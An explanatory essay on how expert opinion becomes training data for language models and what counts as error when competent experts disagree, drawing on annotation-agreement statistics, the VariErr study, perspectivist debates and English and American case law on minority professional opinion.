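# Expert disagreement and error in AI training data where no ground truth exists

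## How expert opinion becomes training data, and what it means to lack ground truth

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to use language from an enormous body of text. It learns how to answer people from a much smaller body of material that humans write or judge for that purpose. For medicine, law, finance and science, AI developers pay experts to do this work. On some questions, an independent check, such as a software test or a later biopsy, can show whether the expert was right. An answer established independently of the experts being checked is called the ground truth. On many other questions, competent experts given the same information defend different answers, and no such check is available. It is then unclear what would count as an error in an expert's contribution, or how anyone would find it.

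Two careful psychiatrists who know the guidelines may disagree about how directive a chatbot should be when someone writes that they have been thinking about suicide. One may hold that the reply must above all avoid harm, so it should name a crisis line, urge the person to call, and leave therapy alone. The other may hold that such a reply can drive the person away. She would rather the chatbot first respond to what the person wrote, ask about it, and work towards a step the person might really take.

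*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) documented a disagreement of this sort among three certified psychiatrists. They rated 360 replies that four AI models had given to invented user messages, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as empathy and potential harm. One psychiatrist said in an interview that they always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another objected to replies that are technically safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. That gap is modest, and three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent the whole profession. But their differences persisted after a 90-minute session in which they practised on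 sample replies and discussed their discrepancies.

### What the experts supply

The experts who do this work, called contributors here, supply three kinds of material. The most direct is the demonstration, an example answer for the AI to imitate. Training adjusts the model so that each word in the demonstration becomes a little more probable after the words before it. Over many examples, the model picks up facts and also habits, such as what to put first, when to send someone to a doctor, and how much doubt to express. If the safety-first psychiatrist writes the answers, the model will tend to open with the crisis line, and nothing in the text marks this as one side of a dispute. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. At that scale, one productive contributor could write a noticeable share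 of the examples.

Writing answers is slow, though, and people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write or define one. Contributors therefore also rank two or more of a model's answers in order of preference. Developers use these preference rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then produces new answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A ranking shows little of what the expert thought, since two physicians can give the same ranking when one prefers an answer for its warmth and the other for its caution.

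A rubric sets out a contributor's reasons as a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to a task. Gold, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, described the practice at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. Experts there write a rubric after consulting others in their field and use it to grade the model's responses. Training then steers the model towards responses that earn good grades. The same people may produce several kinds of material at once. On one project excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, hundreds of contributors wrote questions, then an ideal response to each, then a checklist of the criteria that defined the ideal. Developers often have another language model do the grading, so one expert's rubric can be applied to thousands of attempts. They also use rubrics to test finished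 models, which makes contributors' opinions part of the standard for judging those models.

The weights in a rubric can determine which reply to the suicide question scores higher. An invented rubric might give five points for naming a crisis line in the opening sentences and two for reflecting back what the person wrote, and deduct three for asking personal questions. A brisk reply that only names the crisis line at the start would score 5, while one that reflects, asks a personal question and mentions the crisis line only at the end would score −1. If the rubric instead gave two points for the early crisis line and five for reflecting, with no deduction for questions, the brisk reply would score 2 and the engaged one 5. Whoever sets the weights therefore settles the dispute between the two psychiatrists, possibly without realizing that they disagreed.

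### The business of hiring experts

Specialised companies recruit many of these contributors and sell their work to AI developers. Gold reported an estimate of at least $17 billion for the sector in early 2026, and said Mercor hires most in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law. By November 2026 investors valued Mercor alone at $20 billion, and its annualised gross revenue had reached $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

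The number of experts taking part depends on whether one counts everyone in a company's network or only those being paid for work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), put the company's network at more than five million experts. Both figures can be right only if most of that network works rarely or not at all. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises a network of over 700,000 graduates in *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, and that figure may also include many people who rarely or never work.

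Pay varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* found in September 2026 that Mercor's advertisements offered doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, against an industry average of $31 for AI trainers of all kinds. Recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The platform matters about as much as the profession. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing at $180 an hour on one platform and $37 on another, and for law at $141 and $20, although hiring in different countries may explain part of such gaps. All of these are advertised rates, and actual earnings can be lower.

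The terms of work may also affect what contributors write. Outlier reserves the right to close an account immediately and for any reason, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). This gives an expert with an unusual but well-argued opinion some motive to give the answer a reviewer is likely to expect. The terms alone don't show how often experts do this.

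### Three ways to lack ground truth

Developers need expert opinion least for computer code and formal proofs. If a programmer writes a function to sort a list, a computer can run it on test lists and check whether the output is correct. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, whose checking program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People still have to judge the tests and the formal statement, because the tests may miss a bug and the statement may not capture what the mathematician meant. But once people agree on the tests or the statement, a reviewer's seniority, school and temperament don't affect the result. Developers can use that result directly as the reward in training.

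Most professional questions offer nothing like this, for reasons that people tend to run together.

Sometimes an answer exists but the reviewer does not know it, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously. The missing fact may also be about the user. Which reply is suitable depends on whether the user is fourteen or forty, lives alone, or already has a psychiatrist, but the reviewer sees only a few lines of text. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine the recipient and may each imagine a different one. Two experts who disagree for this reason might agree immediately if they had the user's details. The remedy is a reference book, a reviewer with more relevant expertise, or a question that includes more context.

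In other cases, the answer will be known only later, or only through a test or study that nobody has done. A biopsy may settle a question that a scan left open. A large trial could compare two styles of reply and count how many people went on to seek help. Another of the psychiatrists gave the example of a response that reassures a person now and delays treatment by years. The harm in that case is a fact, but it happens long after the contributor has submitted a rating, and where the contributor can't see it. Developers cannot wait, so they train on the contributor's forecast, and they can seldom correct it later.

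There may also be no single correct answer. Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that this was difficult because people differ about what is funny and humour varies from place to place. More information about the jokes would not remove those differences. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues made a similar point about medicine: "There's no blood test for a good response."

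The absence of a blood test might mean that nothing makes one response better than another, or only that nobody has yet measured what does. Jafari and colleagues conclude that their raters had a genuine disagreement of values, and the interviews support this on some points, especially what an AI should have to disclose about itself. The disagreement over how directive to be with a suicidal user seems to involve facts as well as values. A trial could test which style leads more people to call for help, and how a given user will take a blunt instruction depends on facts about that user. Once both questions are settled, a choice of values remains, such as whether to accept a small added risk for a few people in crisis in order to keep many others talking. Interviews with three clinicians cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from that choice. The distinction matters for training because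 averaging the experts' scores treats an unknown fact, an unmeasured outcome and a difference of values in the same way.

### Measuring agreement

Without an outside check, developers can only compare contributors' judgments with each other. To do this, they need at least two contributors' judgments of the same item, kept as separate records. The general term for what they measure is inter-rater agreement.

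The percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict is the obvious measure of agreement, but it is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented example, two physicians review the same 100 AI answers and each pass 90 of them.

| | Second physician passes | Second physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First physician passes** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
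| **First physician fails** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds respectable. But two people who passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

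Here that gives (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure is so low because, as the table shows, both physicians objected to only two of the 18 answers that drew any objection. If each had passed 50 answers instead of 90, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the pass rates.

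*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI models in the role of counsellor, shows the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two experts judged 100 dialogues harmful or not harmful, and a language model scored the same dialogues. The model's verdicts matched the experts' on 77.9% to 86.8% of items, yet kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387. The paper describes this as strong alignment, and also as "fair" on a conventional scale for kappa. "Fair" is the safer description, because raters can often agree by chance on a set of dialogues built around harmful counselling.

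Kappa in this form suits two judges and simple categories. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which splits up the variation in the ratings:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + residual variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or noise. Jafari and colleagues found an overall ICC of 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies. For single factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and under a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. These low values may partly reflect the replies themselves, because if most are of similar quality, the ICC falls even when raters rarely differ by much. The three psychiatrists' average scores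 were all between 3.6 and 4.2. Averaging the three ratings raises the coefficient to 0.525, which makes the score more reliable than a single opinion but still doesn't check it against anything outside the panel.

Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the answers. Alpha is negative when raters disagree about the same answer more than expected from shuffled ratings. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though each rater is perfectly consistent.

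Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate 360 replies on a factor called boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. Agreement between the raters, measured by alpha, was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies a 2 because she reserved high marks for those that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. A clearly negative alpha suggests that the raters consistently applied different standards, since random carelessness would have left it near zero.

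Experts in psychiatry can agree more closely, even about suicide, when they answer narrower questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot conversations with a rubric named VERA-MH and reached a reliability of about 0.77. One criterion is whether the chatbot confirmed that the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which a reader can largely check against the transcript. Narrower questions also move the contested judgment into the writing of the rubric, since the people who wrote it had already decided that a good reply asks about suicidal thoughts and safety.

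None of these coefficients measures whether the experts are right. Two physicians who learned the same outdated dosing rule will agree perfectly and both be wrong. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues put the profession's accuracy at predicting suicide risk at 54%, so a panel could agree unanimously about which users were in danger and do little better than chance. Low agreement is no more conclusive, because one of two experts who disagree may have been right every time.

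## What "error" can mean when competent experts disagree

A developer who wants to remove errors from expert data has to decide what counts as an error. There are at least five definitions, and a judgment can be an error under one but not another.

Imagine that five psychiatrists compare two chatbot replies to someone who has written about suicide. The short reply only gives a crisis line and urges the person to call. The long one first responds to what the person wrote, then gives the same crisis line. Four psychiatrists choose the short reply. The fifth, Moreno, chooses the long one because she expects it to lead more people to call. Suppose she is right, but the trial that will show it is years away.

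The four who chose the short reply did so for different reasons. Park meant to choose the long one but clicked the wrong button. Hall advises a company whose own chatbot gives short replies, and wants them to become the standard. The other two sincerely put immediate safety first. The crisis line listed in both replies closed last month, and none of the five noticed.

| Is it an error if it… | Moreno's lone, correct choice | Park's misclick | Hall's self-interested choice | The dead phone number that all five passed |
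|---|---|---|---|---|
| conflicts with the facts? | No | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |
| departs from the majority? | Yes | No | No | No |
| breaches the written guidelines? | Depends on the guidelines | Depends on the guidelines | Depends on the guidelines | Only if they require a check |
| is withdrawn by its author? | No | Yes | No | No |
| rests on reasons that peers reject? | Quite possibly | Probably | Probably not | No |

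### Five definitions, one panel

The most natural definition of error is conflict with the facts. It is also the only definition that reliably counts the dead phone number as an error, which anyone can check by calling. But it can't be used to judge the choice between the replies until the trial results are reported, and even then the difference in values will remain. Hall's interest doesn't by itself make his choice false.

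Whether an answer is an error also depends on which facts the task is about. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had medical experts and untrained online workers mark which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence credited a physician with identifying "the relationship between" haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts used their medical knowledge and marked that the first causes the second, which is true but wrong as a reading of the sentence. The untrained workers tended to mark no relation, since the sentence doesn't state which relationship it is.

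Defining error as departure from the majority is convenient because it requires only the labels. On the invented panel, this definition puts only Moreno in error and misses Park's slip, because his mistaken click matched the majority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the confusion to two meanings of "bias". An annotator (someone who labels data) is biased in the statistical sense if her labels lie far from the average, but that doesn't make her prejudiced or careless. She may know more about the case than the others do, in which case the average is misleading. The majority also depends on whom the developer hired. Had Park clicked correctly, the vote would have been three to two, and replacing one psychiatrist could then have reversed it with no change in the patients.

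If an error is a breach of the written guidelines, whoever wrote them decides who is wrong. Moreno is wrong if the guidelines require a crisis line in the first sentence, while the other four are wrong if the reply must respond to the person first. This definition is reasonable for matters that someone has the authority to decide, such as the maximum length of an answer. But an annotator can follow a guideline and record something false. Aroyo and Welty describe a 2002 guideline that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under it, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital, although on a plain reading she had left.

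A fourth definition counts a judgment as an error if the person who made it would withdraw it on reflection. This is close to the everyday idea of a mistake, and it doesn't count Moreno's judgment as an error just because nobody else shares it. Park would withdraw his choice as soon as he saw it again. Nobody would withdraw approval of the phone number, though, because nobody knows the line has closed.

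Under the last definition, experts explain their judgments in writing, and their peers decide whether each explanation supports the judgment. This comes closest to testing whether an answer is in the defensible range, the set of answers that competent experts would accept as reasoned even if they disagreed. Courts face a related question when they decide whether a minority professional opinion is acceptable. Park's explanation would probably argue for the long reply, so his peers would notice that it didn't match his judgment. Hall could write a paragraph about safety that his two sincere colleagues would readily endorse. Whether Moreno's judgment passes depends on whether her peers consider if her reasons make sense or only if they agree with her.

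### VariErr: the same data under two definitions

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) applied the author's test and the peers' test to the same data in *VARIERR NLI*. They describe their work as the first to separate error from legitimate variation, although Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier had tried in 2008, in *Analyzing Disagreements*, to estimate how much disagreement over metaphors came from slips of attention. VariErr added the steps of collecting a reason for every label and then having the annotators judge the reasons.

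The task was natural language inference. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, assumes the premise is true, and decides whether the hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Three master's students in computational linguistics and the first author each labelled 500 such items. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. This first round took each annotator about 26 hours and produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs in total.

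At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, with names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 4 × 1,933 = 7,732 validity judgments. A pair passed the self test if its author said yes, and the peer test if at least two of the other three annotators did. The study counted a label on an item as an error only if every annotator who had given it later rejected their own explanation.

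| Unit | Total | Failed the self test | Failed the peer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-explanation pairs | 1,933 | 221 (11.4%) | 332 (17.2%) |
| Distinct labels on an item | 878 | 129 (14.7%) | 236 (26.9%) |
| Items containing an error | 500 | 188 (37.6%) | 258 (51.6%) |

The error rate in the same dataset is therefore between 11% and 52%, depending on who judges and what is counted. The figures for items must include any item with at least one failed pair, because the 129 withdrawn labels could account for at most 129 of the 188 items. All of these rates are probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers drew the items from a collection of only those sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

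Removing the failed pairs raised agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, in a version that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self test and 0.69 after the peer test. The method itself produces some of this rise, particularly in the peer test, which removes labels that other annotators dislike. The disagreement that remained is more telling. Items still had an average of 1.50 different labels after the self test and 1.28 after the peer test, down from 1.76.

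The two tests differed most over "neutral", the label for cases that the premise leaves open. Of the 153 neutral pairs that failed either test, 92 failed only the peer test; their authors stood by them. This can happen because one reader thinks the text leaves a question open, another thinks it plainly answers it, and rereading gives neither a reason to change their mind.

One item shows how the tests can part ways. The premise was "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis was that these students will be delighted to see how sad it truly is. In the first round:

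- Annotator 1 chose neutral, because the text doesn't make clear whether they will be delighted.
- Annotator 2 chose entailment, because "can savor" implies "will be delighted".
- Annotator 3 chose neutral, because the students might be delighted or might be tortured by what they see.
- Annotator 4 chose contradiction, because to savor something means to understand it and not to enjoy it.

A simple count favours neutral, with two votes against one for entailment and one for contradiction. In the second round, Annotator 4 withdrew the contradiction label, which nobody else accepted either. Annotator 1 also switched, rejecting both neutral explanations and accepting entailment. That left the panel evenly split, with Annotators 1 and 2 for entailment and Annotators 3 and 4 for neutral.

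Under the self test, entailment and neutral both survive because each still has an author who stands by it. That seems a fair description of a word on which careful readers differ. Under the peer test, only neutral survives, even though the annotators were evenly split. The rule leaves out the author's own vote, so Annotator 2's case for entailment and Annotator 3's case for neutral each had one supporter among three peers and failed. Annotator 1 had also written a case for neutral before changing sides. Both remaining supporters of neutral counted as Annotator 1's peers, so that case passed even though Annotator 1 no longer believed it.

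VariErr's data can also be used to check the majority definition. An earlier project had asked 100 online workers to label each of the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked VariErr's 878 labels by how many of those workers had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels had been withdrawn by the annotators who gave them. Each of the other 65 still had the support of at least one annotator who had given it. When the labels were ranked by approval from the study's other annotators instead, 47 of the bottom 100 had been withdrawn. A random 100 would include about 15 withdrawn labels, so rarity is a sign of error, but a developer who deleted the rarest labels would mostly delete considered opinions.

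Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that on ambiguous items annotators disagreed with the consensus more often but withdrew their own labels less often. A developer who counted disagreements with the consensus as errors would therefore find errors in different places from one who counted withdrawn labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions and were not interchangeable, so four others might have produced different error rates.

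### What each test takes for granted

The self test works only if authors are willing to admit a mistake. VariErr's annotators had no obvious stake in whether a sentence about misery implied delight, but Hall does have a stake in his choice. If someone shows it to him again a month later, he will approve it again, perhaps more reliably than an honest colleague who is still thinking the matter over. A sincere contributor whose view few, if any, others in the profession share will also approve his own answer again. Withdrawing an answer is therefore strong evidence that something was wrong with it, but keeping one shows at most that the author is consistent.

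Even when an annotator withdraws a judgment, that judgment may have been correct. Annotators in the second round saw everyone else's reasons before they judged their own. Anonymity kept the authority of particular colleagues from swaying them, but they could still see when nobody else agreed with them. If Moreno read four explanations in favour of the short reply, she might give up a correct judgment, and the dataset would record her original answer as an error.

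It is also unclear whether removing withdrawn labels helps a model. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small language models on VariErr's labels, with and without the withdrawn ones, and tested how well they predicted the answers of 100 online workers on other items. Without the withdrawn labels, one model fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, and the other fell from 0.62 to 0.61. Removing labels that a large language model judged to be poorly supported raised this score, but usually worsened the match with the full spread of the workers' answers. These results don't show that the withdrawn labels were right, because the models were tested against the opinion of a crowd, which partly brings back the majority definition of error.

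The peer test has a different weakness, which comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a school of thought makes up a share p of a profession, the developer picks three peers at random, and peers accept a reason only if they belong to the same school. Under VariErr's rule of two out of three, a member's reasons then pass with this probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is about 90% for a school with 80% of the profession, about 10% for one with 20%, and less than 3% for one with 10%. Small schools would almost disappear from the data, however good their reasons.

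The result changes a lot if peers can accept reasons they don't share. If half of the outsiders would accept a sound argument from the smallest of these schools, its members' reasons would pass about 57% of the time. VariErr contains examples of this. On an item about newspaper prices, one annotator kept the label neutral but also accepted a colleague's explanation for contradiction, which the colleague had meanwhile withdrawn. But on the item about misery, Annotators 3 and 4 rejected the case for entailment, even though "savor" can reasonably be read as "enjoy". A peer test for medicine or law would depend on whether experts would be more generous toward a rival school in their own profession, which is an open question.

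### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Both of VariErr's tests left some items with two or more accepted labels. Researchers disagree about whether a dataset should keep them.

Aroyo and Welty argue that training data should record disagreement between annotators, because it carries information. They compare two sentences that mention antibiotics and typhus. One says that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator marked that antibiotics treat typhus. The other says that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, and annotators split because it only hints at a relation. A single label would present the two sentences as equally clear. Aroyo and Welty instead record how many people chose each relation, and give clear sentences more weight in training. Their medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, so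 a dataset with one label for each would have hidden their disagreement on the rest.

This approach became known as perspectivism, and researchers now apply it well beyond matters of taste. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024), a survey of the field, reports systematic disagreement in seemingly objective tasks too. Cost is one practical obstacle. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers became stable only at about 15 people per sentence, a number that is affordable with online workers but much less so with doctors.

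Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) argue in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* that disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or badly described task, unless researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. In a dataset meant to serve as ground truth, they argue, agreement should be perfect. They discuss an earlier study in which annotators had to say whether some, most or all missiles explode, and gave all three answers. Those who said "some" were probably thinking about missiles that actually explode, and the others about whether missiles can explode. Clarifying which is meant can remove the disagreement without anyone giving up a belief.

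In one procedure, annotators define the key concepts together, label independently, and trace every remaining disagreement to its source. A team of academics tried it when judging the methods and claims of articles on the history of philosophy. They resolved all their disagreements and traced 62% to an annotator scoring similar passages inconsistently, 21% to unclear instructions, 10% to uneven expertise and 7% to simple mistakes. This is good evidence against treating every disagreement as a difference in perspective. But the trial was small, and the annotators mostly judged what an article contained, which is easier to settle by definition than how to answer a suicidal person. Their perfect agreement is also weak evidence that their answers are correct, because the procedure continues until people agree.

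Aroyo and Welty object that stricter guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because annotators must make choices they may not think valid. They call this "perfuming the agreement scores". Oortwijn and colleagues have a good answer, which is to write the perspective into the question. The psychiatrists could judge separately which reply is better for minimising immediate risk and which is better for getting as many people as possible to seek help. Moreno and her colleagues might agree on the first question, and on the second they would at least know that they were disagreeing about a forecast. Oortwijn and colleagues also recommend an "ambiguous" option for unclear cases. They advise flagging the remaining disputes in the dataset rather than letting a "dictator" settle them, whether by personal decision or by majority vote.

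Perspectivists can reply that this only postpones the decision. A chatbot has to send one reply to someone in distress, so somebody must still choose between the two aims. A well-specified task makes that choice visible, which is better than hiding it in an average, but it doesn't show that the choice is right.

The perspectivists also have to explain how informative disagreement differs from a bad answer. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, accuses them of mistaking sincerity for truth. An annotator's honest label, he points out, may reflect tiredness, worry or poor working conditions as much as the text. Aroyo and Welty are open to this criticism because they claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. The dead phone number is a counterexample, since five sincere experts approved it and it still doesn't work. Their claim is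 more plausible for the sentences they studied. A sentence's meaning depends partly on how competent readers understand it, so their agreement is evidence of what it means. But agreement among psychiatrists is no evidence that a phone line is open if none of them has called it. This difference also limits how far VariErr's results about sentences apply to medicine.

Fleisig and colleagues offer the best defence: perspectivists need not accept every answer. An annotator may reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". Researchers should state such limits in advance, although Fleisig and colleagues concede that most leave them unstated. They suggest checking annotators for consistency with their own earlier answers instead of using majority votes, and cite the use of control items whose answers are beyond dispute. These checks would find careless contributors without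 removing Moreno, but they would miss Hall, who is careful and consistent. Aroyo and Welty's own check marks as low quality anyone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and agrees with no other worker. That is a sensible way to catch people who click at random on a mass platform, but it is riskier for expert panels, because on a panel of five it could remove the one expert who is right.

Some disagreements also arise from the options annotators are given. Fleisig and colleagues note that two annotators may prefer different outputs because each values a different quality, and that a third output could have both. For example, a chatbot's first sentence could respond to what the person wrote, and its second could give a working crisis line. Moreno and the two colleagues who put safety first might all prefer that reply, but if they can only choose between the short reply and the long one, the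 data will show them disagreeing.

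## How courts decide whether a minority professional opinion is acceptable

When treatment harms a patient, the patient can often find another doctor who would have acted differently. A court then has to decide whether the treating doctor was negligent (failed to take reasonable care) or merely took one side of a professional disagreement. Judges rarely have medical training and usually can't find out which side is right. English courts have been developing a test for such cases since the 1950s, and a developer could apply the same test to a contributor's contested answer.

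### Bolam and Maynard: a responsible body of opinion

John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in August 1954. Dr Allfrey, who administered it, did not give him a muscle relaxant or have anyone hold down his limbs. The convulsion drove both thigh bones through the sockets of his pelvis.

At the Queen's Bench Division trial of *Bolam Versus Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), psychiatrists disagreed about using relaxant drugs and physical restraint to prevent fractures. Relaxants practically ruled out fractures but carried a small risk of death. Some doctors restrained patients, while others believed that restraint made fractures more likely. Bolam's expert, Dr Randall, gave relaxants to every patient. But when the judge questioned him, he agreed that many competent doctors did not, and that he couldn't call a colleague substandard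 merely for leaving them out.

Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors oppose it. The jurors had to consider whether Randall, who thought it foolhardy to use neither drugs nor restraint, was condemning the hospital's method or only stating his own preference. They did not have to decide which practice was better. McNair added that a doctor's personal belief in a technique is no defence without reasonable grounds, and that no doctor may obstinately keep to an old technique that practically all informed doctors have rejected. His example was a surgeon who doesn't believe in anaesthetics. The jury found that the hospital had not been negligent.

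In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1984, Lord Scarman explained that a court may prefer one body of competent opinion to another, but that this preference is no basis for finding negligence. The case was decided by the House of Lords, then the highest British court. *Doctor Knows Best?* (Keown, 1995) recounts the facts. The doctors thought tuberculosis the most likely diagnosis but feared Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal without prompt treatment. They carried out an exploratory procedure at once instead of waiting weeks for a tuberculosis test, and it damaged a nerve. The trial judge found the patient's expert more convincing and ruled for the patient, but the higher courts reversed his decision.

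### Bolitho: the opinion must withstand analysis

These rulings risked letting a doctor escape liability just by finding a few respectable colleagues to support him. The House of Lords addressed this risk in 1997 in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (Fordham, 1998) describes the case in detail.

Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in little more than an hour he turned white and struggled for breath. Both times, staff called Dr Horn, a senior paediatric registrar, but neither she nor a deputy came. Half an hour after the second episode his airway blocked and his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

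The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come, but denied that it would have changed the outcome. Only intubation (putting a tube into the airway) would have prevented the cardiac arrest. Dr Horn testified that she would not have intubated him, and the judge believed her. The family could therefore win only by showing that a decision not to intubate would have gone against accepted practice.

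The family's five experts testified that any competent doctor would have intubated Patrick after the second episode, because he was heading for respiratory failure. The authority's three experts testified that intubation would have been inappropriate, because the nurses' descriptions did not fit a child who was steadily running short of oxygen. The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that intubation was the safe option, but he would not substitute his own view for the experts'.

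In the House of Lords, Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed with the family that a medical opinion is not always acceptable just because distinguished doctors sincerely support it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a judge may reject an opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis.

The three experts' opinion met this requirement. Intubation carried its own risks because it meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, and the trial judge had accepted the nurses' evidence that Patrick had not behaved as if he were in steady decline. A doctor who thought the danger was lower and the procedure harmful could reasonably have decided against it. The family lost, although five of the eight experts supported them.

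In Hucks v Cole (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin could lead to blood poisoning but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still held him negligent, because penicillin was cheap and easy to give and the experts had no good reason for not giving it.

Mr Justice Green set out what a judge should look for in an expert's opinion in *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), a case about a midwife who gave a second dose of a drug to induce labour. The expert must give the opinion in good faith. Recent experience of the work and a willingness to make concessions count in the expert's favour, while being on the "fringe" of the profession counts against them. Logic matters most, and Green warned that even a highly respectable expert may reach an illogical conclusion.

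### How large the minority must be

In England, a responsible body can be very small. *Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) cites De Freitas v O'Brien (1995), in which eleven specialist spinal surgeons were enough, out of perhaps a thousand surgeons. The courts could protect so small a group because they let the defendant find doctors who shared his view, instead of sampling the profession. Under VariErr's rule, which requires two out of three peers to accept a view, one that only those eleven accepted would pass less than once in 2,000 attempts if the peers were picked at random.

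American states differ on how many doctors must support a minority practice. Several, including Florida, Arizona and Washington, have protected a doctor who follows a "respectable minority". Pennsylvania's "two schools of thought" doctrine is stricter. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient had nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet on his leg, and the trial judge told the jury that it was enough for the surgeon's technique to have a reputable and respected following. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed. It required the surgeon to prove that a "considerable number" of respected practitioners supported the technique, though not necessarily a majority, and declined to set a figure. Eleven surgeons in a thousand might well be too few to pass this test, whatever their reasons.

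### Later limits on deference

English courts no longer apply the Bolam test to everything a doctor does. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, even if a responsible body of doctors would not mention them. Patients have a right to decide which risks to take with their own health, so doctors can't rely on professional custom to determine what patients need to know.

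*Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) points out that Montgomery did not define when an alternative treatment is reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court returned that question to the profession, whose opinion must still be logical under Bolitho. When several treatments are reasonable, a doctor still can't describe only their preferred one, as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains.

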